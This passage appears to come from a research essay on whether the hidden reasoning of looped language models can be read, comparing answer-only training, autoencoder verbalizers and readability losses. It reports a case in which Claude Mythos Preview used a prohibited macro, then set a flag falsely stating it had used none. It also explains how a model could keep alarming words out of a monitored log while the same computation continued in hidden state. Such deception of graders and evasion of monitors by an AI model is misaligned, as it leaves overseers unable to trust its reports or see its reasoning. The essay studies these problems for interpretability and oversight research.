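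The closest evidence comes from the version of LOTUS that Fan and colleagues trained only on answers. It solved 63.3% of the problems, but the leading token matched the written solution at just 9.4% of positions. Training on answers alone therefore produced a capable model without readable steps. This doesn't show that such training would destroy existing readability, because this version had never learned to display the steps. The measure is also strict, because training without a step loss doesn't reward the model for putting a number in the exact position where the written solution has it.

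In the same experiment, a version trained only on the step loss matched just 9.1% of solution tokens. Fan and colleagues explain that it lacked the guidance of the answer loss, but predicting those tokens was its only task, so one would still expect it to do reasonably well. The training run may have failed for some other reason, so the comparison is worth repeating.

Autoencoders differ on the third test because a developer can train a new verbalizer after the model has changed. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro that its instructions prohibited, then set a flag to indicate that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. An old verbalizer may also work on a modified model, but less reliably. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*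 applied unchanged verbalizers to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

For the other methods, a developer could keep a readability loss in place during reinforcement learning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains a model so that its states are easier to decode, and measures the resulting increase in prediction error over a control model, which it calls a "tax". The same measurement would work for a looped model, with a separate figure for each loop. The developer would have to reward agreement between the readout and the model's actual computation. If the developer only punished alarming words in the log, the model could learn to keep them out while the same computation continued in parts of the state that the output matrix does not show.
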